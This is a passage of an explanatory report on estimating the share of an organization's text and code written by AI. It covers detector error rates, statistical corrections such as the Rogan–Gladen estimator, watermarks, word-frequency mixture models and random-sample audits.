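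A detector that makes no errors on a sample of n items could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 0.6% for Epoch AI's 495 passages and 1.5% for the 200 texts. The limit for Epoch AI is probably somewhat higher, because the passages came from only 99 authors. At an error rate of 0.6%, a detector would mark 60 of a company's 10,000 human-written documents as AI-generated.

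Short texts are harder to classify, and many customer-service replies are under 50 words. On passages of that length, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews and GPTZero's reached 3.3%. GPTZero also missed far more AI passages than Pangram did, and Originality.ai gave no score for some passages.

The error rate also depends on how the user treats uncertain verdicts. Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "mixed" as well as "human" or "AI". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts counted as AI use. A low published rate for the "AI" label therefore doesn't apply to a count that also includes "mixed" texts.

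Detectors agree less often on real documents than these tests suggest. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had marked as AI-generated and 500 it had marked as human. The two detectors disagreed on 118, and in 108 of those cases only Pangram marked the article as AI-generated. If both had error rates of 1% to 3%, they would have disagreed on a few dozen articles at most. Newspaper articles may be harder to classify because journalists edit AI drafts or use AI for only part of a story.

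A detector that relies on predictability would be more likely to mark the work of people writing in a second language as AI-generated, because a smaller vocabulary makes text more predictable. The low false positive rates above don't settle whether this happens, because Epoch AI used well-known writers, and Jabarian and Imas broke their results down by type of text, not by the writer's first language. Karr and colleagues warn that AI translation or editing could cause students' own work to be marked, but they did not test multilingual writers either.

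### Edited and disguised prose

Karr and colleagues asked a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to improve the wording of 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the reworded older abstracts and 80% of the reworded recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. When the model wrote abstracts from scratch after reading the article, Pangram missed under 3%. GPTZero missed about 15%, which suggests that even unedited AI prose can be hard to detect in scientific writing.

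Karr and colleagues count a detector's flag on an AI-improved abstract as a false alarm, because the ideas and the first draft were human. Most of these flags are errors if the goal is to measure the share of text that AI wrote, but they are correct if the goal is to measure the share that AI helped with. The problem for the second measure is that the detectors missed between 20% and 62% of the assisted texts. The AI may also have changed much more than grammar, since the prompt asked for better, more human-sounding prose and required at least some changes.

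Adjusting the threshold does not separate light editing from full drafting. When Karr and colleagues raised Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of AI-improved recent abstracts that it flagged fell only from 85% to 80%. Pangram could give a fairly accurate count for an organization where staff paste in complete AI drafts, but its figure would have no clear meaning if they mostly use AI to polish their own writing.

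Neither commercial detector flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025, with rates from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology. A permanent bias against humanities vocabulary is unlikely to explain theology's high rate, because the older theology abstracts were not flagged. Real AI use is more plausible, but nobody recorded how the abstracts were written, so the detector's result cannot be checked.

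Deliberately disguising AI text lowers recall much more. When models were asked to imitate an author in Epoch AI's test, 10% to 18% of the texts escaped detection, and Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's scientific imitations. Software that paraphrases AI text to make it look human can be more effective. Karr and colleagues tested one such program, which reduced the recall of both Pangram and GPTZero to 4% or less, but they did not check whether the paraphrased abstracts kept their scientific meaning.

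Jabarian and Imas had tested a different paraphrasing program a year earlier. GPTZero missed about half or more of the rewritten texts in most categories, but Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer ones. The two tests also used different detector versions and types of text, so they don't show which difference mattered most. Still, a detector that resists one paraphrasing program may not resist another.

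There is less evidence on editing by hand. Epoch AI left it out, so its miss rates don't cover a person who reworks a model's draft sentence by sentence. This gap matters for measuring a company's AI share because careful staff edit what they publish.

### Code from unfamiliar sources

Code detectors can do very well on code that resembles their training examples. Orel and colleagues report scores of about 99 out of 100 for the detector they built in *Droid*. Performance falls sharply on other kinds of code.

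Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026), in *AICD Bench*, tested this with two million code samples from 77 models and human programmers, in nine programming languages. For one task, they trained detectors on solutions to algorithm puzzles in Python, Java and C++, then tested them on other languages and on research and general-purpose software. The table gives the average macro F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro F1 averages the F1 for human code with the F1 for AI code.

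| Test code | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Familiar type, familiar language | 0.63 |
| Familiar type, new language | 0.42 |
| New type, familiar language | 0.20 |
| New type, new language | 0.21 |

Random guessing scored 0.46 on the full test. Detector scores fell more on a new type of code than on a new language, presumably because research scripts and web software look so different from puzzle solutions. All the detectors mislabeled certain human samples as AI, but at least one detector correctly identified each AI sample. Using such a detector to survey open-source projects would therefore risk overstating the AI share.

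These detectors were baselines, and more careful training helps. In SemEval-2026 Task 13, a research competition on the same problem, about 457,000 of the 500,000 training samples were in Python (*FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, 2026). The test added five other languages and new types of software. A standard baseline scored 0.305, while the system in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken, 2026) scored 0.789. The system in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) scored 0.845, down from 0.993 on validation data. *MultiAIGCD* (2025) found an especially large drop in performance on Go when a detector's training had not included it.

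New AI models seem to reduce detectors' performance less than new types of code do. Xu and colleagues tested their detector on files from four models that weren't in its training data, produced in the same way as the training files. Its macro F1 was 0.894, against 0.891 for files from models that were in the training data. However, all of these models were recent, so the result doesn't show that a detector trained on GPT-4-era code would still work.

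In the same study, the detector missed many AI-involved files when the false positive rate had to stay low. On 19,445 files from projects created before 2022, four versions of the detector had false positive rates of 0.55% to 0.81%, although the rate for the programming language with the most false positives was about ten times the average. With the rate set at 1%, the best version caught 48.4% of AI-involved files, averaged over six kinds of AI involvement. On the Droid samples, one version caught 14.5% at that rate, and 94.0% after Xu and colleagues retrained it on the Droid training data. A company would need a large set of its own code with known authorship to benefit from such retraining.

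AI-generated code can be disguised too. Orel and colleagues prompted or trained models to write more like human programmers for *Droid*, and GPTZero detected only 10% of the resulting code. A detector trained on similar examples caught 92%, and its larger version had a false positive rate of 2%. This suggests that detector developers can counter a disguise once they have samples of it.

### Code that people and AI wrote together

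Much AI-generated code ends up inside files that people wrote. Xu and colleagues found that the strongest conventional classifier in their comparison had an AUC of about 0.95 on files written entirely by AI, but only 0.647 and 0.565 on two sets of files where AI code was scattered among human code. One reason is that if AI wrote 20 lines of a 400-line file, a score for the whole file mostly reflects the other 380. Another is that the model is given the surrounding code and copies its naming and layout, which makes the 20 lines themselves harder to recognize.

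Scoring each line separately avoids the dilution but leaves little evidence per line. When Xu and colleagues did this on the code from before 2022, they wrongly marked 17.3% of the lines as AI-generated. A manager who saw those lines highlighted could easily mistake them for proof that AI was used.

Patterson and colleagues at the bank Capital One built a test from 4,196 Python files in which language models had replaced some of the human lines. The detector from *Droid* identified 99.4% of the substantial lines written by one model, but humans had written about three-quarters of the lines it marked as AI-generated. The test was severe for this detector, because its developers had trained it on samples of at least six lines.

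AIGCode Detector, which judges code by how predictable it is, had the best line-level F1 in their test, at 0.56. Even that score overstates the program's usefulness, because the reported figures are probably averages over human and AI lines. Several of its F1 scores are lower than both the precision and the recall reported with them, which is impossible for a single class. Guessing gives an average recall of 0.5, and AIGCode Detector's ranged from 0.49 to 0.57.

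Detectors are also poor at distinguishing AI-assisted code from AI-authored code. The best classifier in *AICD Bench* sorted samples into human, AI, hybrid and deliberately disguised AI code. It labelled 39% of the hybrid samples correctly and 58% as fully AI-generated. When the three AI categories are combined, it flagged 98% of the hybrid code as involving AI, but also 23% of the human code.

### Watermarks

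A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's operator inserts while the model generates text. In a common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into favoured and unfavoured halves, differently at every step, and the model chooses favoured tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens and check whether there are more than chance would produce.

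Suppose a text has 200 tokens. Without a watermark, about 100 would be favoured tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.1. If the watermark raises the favoured fraction to 65%, the count is 130, which is 4.2 standard deviations above chance. Fewer than one in 10,000 texts without a watermark would have a count that high.

Code leaves a model fewer choices than prose does. After `for i in`, only a few continuations make sense, and changing a bracket or a function's name can break the program. If the model can choose freely for only 40 of the 200 tokens, the same preference yields 26 favoured tokens among those 40 and about 80 among the other 160, for a total of 106. That is 0.8 standard deviations above chance, and about one in five unmarked programs would score at least as high. Reaching 4.2 standard deviations again would take about 5,000 tokens, 25 times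 as many. Renaming variables or rewriting some of the lines would weaken the pattern further.

Watermarks also need the cooperation of the model's operator. Wang and colleagues rejected them for their survey of public code for this reason, and because watermarks can't identify code that already exists. A company whose staff use several AI tools would need every vendor to add a watermark and provide a way to check for it. Staff could still run an open-weight model without a watermark on their own computers.

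## Estimating a share from imperfect detector results

A detector that is too unreliable to classify a single document can still give a good estimate of the AI share across thousands if the user knows how often it misses AI text and how often it labels human text as AI. Simple arithmetic can then correct the total, even though nobody knows which individual results are wrong.

### Correcting the count

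Suppose AI wrote 3,000 of a company's 10,000 documents, and the company runs a detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. The detector flags 2,700 of the AI documents and 700 of the 7,000 human ones, for a total of 3,400, or 34% of all documents. About one flagged document in five is human work, so a flag would be poor evidence against an individual employee. But the company can still use the total to estimate the share that AI wrote.

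If p is the true AI share, r the recall and f the false positive rate, the fraction flagged is

F = r × p + f × (1 − p).

Subtracting f from both sides gives F − f = p × (r − f), so

p = (F − f) / (r − f).

For this company, that is (34 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 30%. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, as *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) does for coronavirus antibodies.

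The formula is reliable only with many items, because chance errors don't average out in small samples. If the 10,000 documents are a random sample from a larger collection, the 95% sampling interval around the 30% is about ±1.2 percentage points. With a sample of eight, it would be roughly ±40 points.

### How wrong error rates change the answer

The estimate also depends on using the right recall and false positive rate for the documents being checked. Suppose the company's 90% recall came from a test on older AI models, and the detector catches only 70% of text from the models that staff use now. With the same 34% flagged, the estimated share is then 24 / 60, or 40%. If the recall is right but the false positive rate is really 5%, the share is 29 / 85, or 34%. The flagged fraction is the same in each case, so it can't show which estimate is correct.

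Whether an error in recall or in the false positive rate matters more depends on the AI share. Near the true values, a one-point error in the false positive rate moves the estimate by (1 − p) / (r − f) points, and a one-point error in recall moves it by p / (r − f) points. For the company above, the estimate moves by about 0.9 and 0.4 points, respectively. If AI had written 80% of the documents, it would move by 0.25 and 1 point. Errors in the false positive rate therefore matter more for a newspaper with little AI text, while errors in recall matter more for a software company where AI writes most of the code.

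Every error grows as the two rates approach each other, because the formula divides by the difference between them. In the table, three detectors each examine 10,000 items, and the formula gives an AI share of 30% for all three. The last two columns give the true share if the false positive rate is two percentage points lower or higher than the user thinks.

| Recall | Assumed false positive rate | Flagged | Sampling interval | Share if rate is 2 points lower | Share if rate is 2 points higher |
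|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 34% | ±1.2 points | 32% | 28% |
| 60% | 30% | 39% | ±3.2 points | 34% | 25% |
| 45% | 35% | 38% | ±9.5 points | 42% | 13% |

With a million items, the third detector's sampling interval would shrink to about ±1 point. An analyst could then publish an estimate of 30% ± 1 when the true share was 42%. More data narrows the interval but doesn't correct the error caused by a wrong false positive rate.

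A better interval includes the uncertainty in r and f, which someone had to measure on a limited number of items of known origin. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* gives a variance with three parts, one for the main sample and one for each error rate. In the notation used here,

variance of p ≈ [F(1 − F)/n + p² × r(1 − r)/a + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/h] / (r − f)²,

where n is the number of items in the main sample, a the number of AI items used to measure recall, and h the number of human items used to measure the false positive rate. If the company's detector had been through a test on 100 AI documents and 100 human ones, the interval would be ±5.7 points instead of ±1.2. About four-fifths of that variance comes from the 100 human documents. Testing the detector on more of them would help far more than scanning another 10,000 documents of unknown origin.

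*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) faced this problem in studying peer review. It used a language model to judge whether points by different reviewers were similar in 65,704 pairs, but estimated the model's error rates from only 164 pairs. The researchers recalculated the corrected share 10,000 times, each time redrawing both the papers and the error rates at random, and took the interval from the spread of the results. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), on drug discovery, recommends a similar procedure and warns that a weak classifier can make the interval too wide to be informative.

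Resampling the test data accounts for random error in the test results, but not for bias from testing the detector on text unlike the text being measured. The peer-review study states that its correction assumes the same error rates across all pairs. This assumption is hard to meet for AI detectors, because recall varies with the model, the type of text and the amount of editing.

### Few flags, mismatched units and comparisons

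The formula can give impossible answers. If a detector with a false positive rate of 10% and a recall of 90% flags 8% of a company's documents, the estimated share is −2.5%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the estimate is negative whenever the flagged fraction is below the false positive rate. This may be due to chance, or the detector's false positive rate may be lower on this company's documents than it was in the test.

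A collection may contain AI-generated text even if a detector flags nothing in a sample. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated checker for AI agents that handle transactions. The checker caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and it raised no flags in one batch. Suppose an AI-text detector with the same 20% recall and no false positives flags none of 100 documents. It could still flag about 3% of the larger collection, so the AI share could be as high as 15%.

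*Catching One in Five* also warns against measuring recall in one unit and flags in another. Its 20% recall was a share of failure patterns, but the formula needed a share of conversation turns. People measuring code can make the same mistake if they test a detector on functions written entirely by AI and then apply that recall to files in which AI wrote a few lines.

Comparing groups can be safer than estimating a single share. If the error rates are the same in both groups, the difference in flagged fractions is (r − f) times the true difference, with no offset from false positives. Suppose AI wrote 10% of one department's documents and 40% of another's. A detector with a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 30% would flag 33% and 42%. This ranks the departments correctly but shrinks the gap from 30 points to 9. If the error rates differ between departments, even the ranking can be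 wrong.

### Python functions in six countries

Daniotti and colleagues trained the classifier described in the previous section, then used the formula to estimate how much open-source code AI was writing. Their data covered 5 million Python functions from 2019 to 2024, by about 100,000 developers in the United States and 60,000 in five other countries. The first version of the study put the US share at about 30% by the end of 2024, and the version in the journal *Science*, Daniotti et al. (2026), gives 29%. The table uses the revised figures from Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, a summary by the lead researchers' institute in Vienna.

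| Country | AI share of Python functions, end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| United States | 29% |
| France | 24% |
| Germany | 23% |
| India | 20% |
| Russia | 15% |
| China | 12% |

These figures are out of date. The US share had been about 5% in 2022, and the data end before Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025. The summary's headline is also too broad, because it refers to "new software code" when the study measured only functions in open-source Python projects.

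The accuracy of the US figure, 29%, depends on whether the classifier's recall was the same on real code as in the test. If it was lower, the figure is too low. *Science* reports that the classifier recognizes code from newer models and from real chatbot conversations somewhat less accurately, but that retraining helps. The replication files, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), list the newer models as Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4.1 and o3, all of which later models have replaced.

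The comparison between countries also assumes that the classifier's error rates were the same everywhere. Developers in China and Russia had restricted access to American models, so they may have used others that the classifier recognized less often. As a hypothetical example, if the classifier had a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% in both the US and China, a Chinese share of 12% would correspond to 19.6% of functions flagged. If recall in China was instead 60%, with the same false positive rate, that flagged fraction would mean a share of 19%. A difference in recall could therefore explain part of the gap with the US, though probably not all of it.

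Daniotti and colleagues are more confident in their US estimate because it is similar to the figures reported for Microsoft and Amazon. The Microsoft figure, at least, is weak support because Nadella gave no unit or method for it.

Daniotti and colleagues also repeated their analysis on data from before 2022 as a placebo test. Capable coding tools were not yet widely available, so nearly all the AI use that the classifier found in those years must have been false positives. If these were more common among productive developers, the study could mistake the classifier's errors for an effect of AI on output. The test found no statistically significant link between detected AI use and output, with p-values from 0.05 to 0.22. The lowest is borderline, and the test had far fewer observations than the main analysis (about 61,000 instead of 287,000 for the number of commits). It also checks only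 the link with output. If the assumed false positive rate were wrong by the same amount for everyone, the national shares would be wrong and the placebo test would not detect the error.

Estimates for individual developers are much less certain than the national ones. Daniotti and colleagues calculated each developer's AI use from eight functions at a time, so chance could move the result by tens of percentage points. The measured effects of AI grew when they averaged over more functions, as one would expect if random errors had been making the effects look smaller.

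### Newspapers and web pages

When a detector has very few false positives, the correction barely changes the estimate. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* reports that Pangram marked 9.1% of recent articles as AI-generated or mixed, and cites a false positive rate of 0.08% from Jabarian and Imas. With that rate and a recall of 97%, the corrected share would be 9.3%.

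In the check described in the previous section, GPTZero marked as AI 392 of the 500 articles that Pangram had marked as AI, and 10 of the 500 that Pangram had marked as human. If both samples were representative of the whole survey, GPTZero would have marked about 9.0% of all articles as AI, almost the same share as Pangram. This is reassuring, although two detectors can make the same errors.

Differences between publishers were much larger than any plausible correction for detector error. The University of Maryland's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed* covered 186,000 articles from 1,500 newspapers in the summer of 2025. AI was involved in 1.7% of articles in papers with a circulation above 100,000, compared with 9.3% in smaller ones. Boone News Media had the highest share of any large owner, at 20.9%, followed by Advance Publications at 13.4%. These shares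 include articles marked "mixed", meaning that a detector found both human and AI passages. The label doesn't show what the journalist used AI for.

For *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026), Pew Research Center ran 490,000 English-language web pages through Open Pangram. Pew acknowledges that detectors misclassify individual documents but argues that very large collections still reveal patterns. A large collection evens out chance errors, but a 3% false positive rate adds about three percentage points to a small share whether the collection has a thousand pages or a million. The choice of denominator made a bigger difference here. ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing* reports that 10% of the pages sampled in July 2026 had significant signs of AI authorship, compared with 35% of those published since ChatGPT's launch.

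### Fitting a mixture of word frequencies

Researchers can also estimate a share without classifying individual documents. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) introduced a method that treats a whole body of text as a mixture of human and AI writing, then finds the proportions that best explain its vocabulary.

Suppose the word "crucial" appears in 2% of human sentences and 10% of AI sentences. If it appears in 4% of a company's sentences, the AI share α must satisfy 0.02 × (1 − α) + 0.10 × α = 0.04, which gives α = 25%. This is the Rogan–Gladen formula again, with the word serving as a very weak detector with 10% recall and a 2% false positive rate.

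The full method combines many words. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. In reference texts of known origin, count the fraction of human sentences that contain each word, and the fraction of AI sentences that do.
2. For each sentence in the text under study, calculate its probability under the human frequencies, P. Multiply together the frequency of every word that the sentence contains and, for every word it lacks, one minus that word's frequency.
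3. Calculate Q in the same way from the AI frequencies.
4. Give the sentence a mixture likelihood of L(α) = (1 − α) × P + α × Q.
5. Choose the α that makes the sum of ln L(α) over all the sentences as large as possible.

The calculation assumes that words occur independently, but they don't (for example, "press" makes "release" more likely). Validation on texts of known origin can show whether this matters in practice.

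*Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) stresses that the estimate applies to the collection as a whole, not to any individual text. An estimate of 20% could mean that AI wrote one document in five, or a fifth of every document.

The human reference texts have to resemble the text under study. If "crucial" had appeared in 3% of the company's own sentences before it used AI, the estimate above would be (4 − 3) / (10 − 3), or 14%, instead of 25%. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) examines this problem in academic writing by comparing a pooled human baseline with a separate one for each combination of country and field. It includes a placebo test on publications from 2021, when the true AI share was essentially zero. A company could run the same test on its own documents from before ChatGPT.

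### Press releases, job advertisements and UN statements

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society*, applied the mixture method to text from organizations. They counted text as AI-assisted if a language model had generated or substantially modified it, beyond fixing spelling and grammar. They created the AI reference texts by having a model reduce human documents to outlines and then expand the outlines into full prose. The human reference texts were from 2021, except those for the United Nations, which were from 2019.

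The preprint by Liang and colleagues reports tests of the method on documents from 2022, before ChatGPT, mixed with AI text in known proportions from 0% to 25%. Every estimate for press releases was too high, by 2.1 to 3.3 percentage points. For PRNewswire, a distribution service used mainly by larger companies, a true share of 5.0% was estimated at 8.3%, with an interval of ±0.3 points. In all 44 tests on corporate and UN press releases, the true share lay outside the interval. The intervals measured sampling error accurately enough but didn't include bias, which was the main error.

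Because the bias was steady, the test results can also be used to correct the published estimates. The last column below shows the true share that would have produced each estimate, found by interpolating between the test results.

| Press releases | Period | Published estimate | Estimate for text with no AI | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newswire | To September 2024 | 23.8% | 2.3% | About 21% |
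| PRNewswire | To September 2024 | 16.5% | 2.9% | About 13% |
| United Nations country teams | July to September 2024 | 13.7% | 2.5% | About 11% |

The correction applies only if the AI text in real press releases resembles the AI text in the tests. Liang and colleagues call their figures a lower bound because the method can't reliably detect AI text that people have heavily edited. Given the upward bias, the published figures are lower bounds only if the method missed edited text amounting to at least two or three percentage points.

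The unit also changed between versions. The method estimates the fraction of sentences written by AI, so the preprint's abstract attributes up to 24% of press-release text to AI. The journal abstract instead gives 24% as the share of press releases that involve AI-assisted writing. If AI wrote a few sentences in most releases, that share would be far higher than 24%.

In LinkedIn job advertisements, the estimated AI share across all employers was 3% to 4% when the data ended in October 2023. Among firms that posted no more than two vacancies a year, it peaked at 6% to 10%. Within that group, it reached 14.1% for companies founded after 2015 and 4.0% for those founded before 1980. The bias was smaller here, at 0.5 to 2.3 points, so it can't explain the 10-point gap between newer and older firms. Large employers may have used less AI, but they also repost old advertisements, which would lower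 their share even if AI wrote all their new ones.

In most of these series, the estimates rose quickly in 2023 and then levelled off. Liang and colleagues suggest that adoption may have reached a limit, or that AI text had become harder to distinguish from human writing. In the second case, the estimates could level off while the AI share kept rising. For example, a detector with a 10% false positive rate and 90% recall flags 26% of the text when AI writes 20% of it. If the AI share rises to 32% while recall falls to 60%, the detector still flags 26%. An analyst who still assumed 90% recall would report no growth, although the AI share had risen by more than half.

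### When both approaches fail

Changes in AI models affect both methods in this way. Liang and colleagues repeated their press-release analysis with reference texts from a newer version of GPT-4 and got slightly higher estimates. An organization that tracks its share over several years therefore needs new reference texts and new recall tests each time its staff switch models. It should also recalculate earlier figures where the old models' text is still relevant, or part of any change in the estimates will come from the new reference texts.

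Human writing changes too. People who read a lot of AI text may start to use words that are common in it, which would raise the false positive rate. For the company at the start of this section, a rise in that rate from 10% to 15% would lower the correct estimate from 30% to 25%. Measuring this change requires recent texts whose authors can be shown not to have used AI, because older human texts predate it.

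Counts of typical AI phrases are an especially weak basis for estimating how much text AI wrote. The Decoder's *Corporate America's favorite ChatGPT phrase doubled twice since 2024* reports on a search by the financial magazine Barron's, which found a fourfold rise in sentences of the form "It's not just a ___, it's a ___" in press releases, shareholder letters and analyst calls. The rise is good evidence that corporate language has changed, but it doesn't show how much of the text AI wrote, because executives and their speechwriters can pick up the phrase themselves.

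The same objection applies to counts of "excess" words. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* extrapolates word frequencies linearly from 2021 and 2022 and treats any later excess as a lower bound on AI use. If a word would normally appear in 2% of abstracts and now appears in 12%, the estimate is that AI was involved in at least 10% of abstracts. This is a lower bound only if no human author has started using the word more often.

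Both formulas also assume that all text is either human or AI, so they can mislead when AI only edits the text. Suppose a company's staff write everything themselves and then have AI polish it, and Pangram flags 64% of the polished text and GPTZero 38%, as they did with Karr and colleagues' polished older abstracts. If we assume no false positives and use the detectors' recall on fully AI-written abstracts (about 97% for Pangram and 85% for GPTZero), the formula gives an AI share of 66% with Pangram and 45% with GPTZero. The true AI-authored share is 0% and the true AI-assisted share is 100%, so both estimates are wrong under either definition.

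Adding a third category to the formula doesn't solve this by itself. If a is the share that AI wrote, b the share that it polished and m the fraction of polished text that the detector flags, then

F = r × a + m × b + f × (1 − a − b).

One flagged fraction isn't enough to determine both a and b. A second detector that responds differently to polished text would provide a second equation, but the company would then need six error rates instead of two, and m would still depend on how heavily staff let the AI edit.

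Bao and colleagues' program MixDetect measures how much AI has edited a text instead of forcing the text into one category. The score rises when AI edits a text further, falls when a person edits AI text, and hardly changes when one person edits another's writing. The program also did well at sorting texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated, with a macro F1 of 0.916. But an average score can't replace the AI-authored share, because a company that uses AI to lightly edit every document can get the same average as one that uses AI to write a few documents in full.

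## Auditing a random sample

An organization can estimate its AI share by drawing items at random and investigating how each was made. Auditors with access to its records can use evidence that the finished text or code doesn't contain, such as session logs and the author's own account. A random sample also includes items with no AI mark, so auditors can estimate how much AI use a count of marks misses.

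### Drawing the sample

The auditor starts with a complete list of the output, such as the 10,000 pull requests a company merged in a quarter. The list should come from version control, because an AI tool's dashboard would leave out work that people did without that tool.

Next, the auditor splits the list into groups and draws items at random from each. Splitting by team, size and whether an item has an AI mark is useful because the AI share probably differs between these groups. But six teams, three sizes and two marking categories (marked and unmarked) make 36 groups, so 400 checks would cover only about 11 items in each. In a simpler design, the auditor splits the list only by marking, sorts each part by team and size, and takes items at a fixed interval from a random starting point. This spreads the sample across teams and sizes without creating a separate group for each combination.

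An auditor can also group items by a detector's scores, even if the detector is too weak to label single items. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors on GitHub commits after removing the coding agents' signatures. Agents had made 5.9% of the test commits, but 31.6% of the 1% that one detector scored highest. An auditor could check a larger share of the high-scoring unmarked items, then weight the results to correct for this.

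The auditor has to keep the items drawn. Replacing a pull request because its author is on leave or its logs are missing would bias the sample toward work that is easy to trace.

A random sample of pull requests estimates the AI share of pull requests. If the company wants the AI share of lines, and 100 huge pull requests contain half the lines, the auditor should check all 100 and sample the rest. Otherwise the result would depend heavily on which of the huge ones were drawn.

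### Establishing each item's origin

Session logs show what an AI tool wrote, and the edit history shows what people changed afterward. An interview can reveal AI use that left neither kind of record, such as a function pasted from a private chat. Auditors need all three, because a log of generated code shows little about what was kept. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) linked almost 18,000 logged coding-agent sessions to the resulting commits and found that only 59.4% of the code the agents produced reached a commit.

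Two people should then label each item independently, following a written rule and without seeing any AI mark. The rule matters most for mixed work, because labellers could reasonably disagree about whether it is AI-authored. Baumann and colleagues found that agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code in 41.1% of sessions and none of it in 25.0%. Both people and agents contributed in the remaining 33.9%.

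The two sets of labels will match partly by chance. If each labeller calls 70% of items AI-authored, they would agree on 58% even if they labelled at random (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With 90% observed agreement, kappa is 0.32 / 0.42, or 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. A third person can settle the disagreements. High agreement doesn't prove the labels are right, because both labellers may have relied on the same incomplete log.

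### How many items to check

For a simple random sample of n items with an AI share of p,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

The 95% margin is about 1.96 standard errors on either side. Solving for n gives the number of items needed for a margin m:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

| Margin | Items needed if the share is 50% | Items needed if the share is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 385 | 139 |
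| ±3 points | 1,068 | 385 |
| ±2 points | 2,401 | 865 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 | 3,458 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many checks. The size of the whole collection has little effect on the number of checks needed unless the sample is a large part of it. If the AI-generated share is 50%, a company with a million pull requests needs 385 checks for a margin of ±5 points, while one with 1,000 needs 278.

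The simple margin fails when the sample is small or the share is close to 0% or 100%. If auditors find no AI-authored items among 50, it gives 0% ± 0, as if they had proved that there were none in the whole collection. The Wilson interval avoids this:

(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 0 out of 50, it runs from 0% to 7.1%.

### A two-group audit

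Suppose 6,000 of the company's 10,000 pull requests have an AI mark and 4,000 do not. Auditors check 200 from each group and find that AI wrote 95% of the marked ones and 30% of the unmarked ones. Each result counts in proportion to its group's size:

AI share = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 69%.

To get the standard error, the auditor squares each group's weight, multiplies it by that group's p(1 − p)/n, adds the two results and takes the square root:

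√(0.6² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 200 + 0.4² × 0.30 × 0.70 / 200) = 1.6 points.

The two-group design has a 95% margin of error of about ±3 points. A simple random sample would have given ±4.5 points with 400 checks, and would have needed about 840 checks to match that margin.

| Group | Part of all pull requests | AI-authored | Wilson interval | Part of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 60% | 95% | 91.0%–97.3% | 34% |
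| Unmarked | 40% | 30% | 24.1%–36.7% | 66% |

The unmarked group accounts for two-thirds of the variance, although it is the smaller group. Nearly all marked pull requests have the same kind of author, so the 200 marked items vary little. An unmarked pull request could easily be the work of either a person or an AI, so p(1 − p) is more than four times as large (0.21 instead of 0.0475). Checking another 200 items would reduce the overall margin of error from ±3.1 points to ±2.6 if all were unmarked, or to ±2.8 if all were marked.

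The audit also measures the marks' precision and recall. Precision is 95%, and recall is 83%, because 57 of the 69 percentage points of AI-authored work come from the marked group.

The origin of unmarked items is also harder to determine, and a bigger sample doesn't make it easier. Suppose the auditors find that AI wrote 60 of the 200 unmarked pull requests and people wrote 100, but they can't determine the origin of the other 40. The AI share of the unmarked group is then between 30% and 50%, and the overall share is between 69% and 77%, before accounting for sampling error.

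Horikawa and colleagues describe a real case of this kind. The maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request that added 8,770 lines across 95 files, calling it likely AI-generated. The commits had no agent signature, and the contributor said they had used AI tools only to complete code as they typed. The public evidence doesn't show who was right. Session logs might have, if the contributor had kept and shared them.

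### Correcting a detector with a small audit

An organization can combine a small audit with a detector run on all of its output. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the general method. The correction formula in the previous section needs the detector's recall and false positive rate, which often come from tests on other material. With prediction-powered inference, the organization instead measures the detector's net error on a random sample of its own output.

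For an average, the estimate is the mean prediction over the whole collection plus the mean error in the labelled sample, as *PERRY* (2025) sets out. Applied to an AI share, this becomes

AI share = F + (M − W) / n,

where F is the fraction that the detector flags in the whole collection, n is the number of audited items, M is the number of AI items among them that the detector missed, and W is the number of human items that it wrongly flagged. Suppose a detector flags 60% of the 10,000 pull requests. In a simple random sample of 400, auditors find that it missed 52 AI-authored ones and wrongly flagged 16 human ones. The estimate is 60% + 36 / 400, or 69%.

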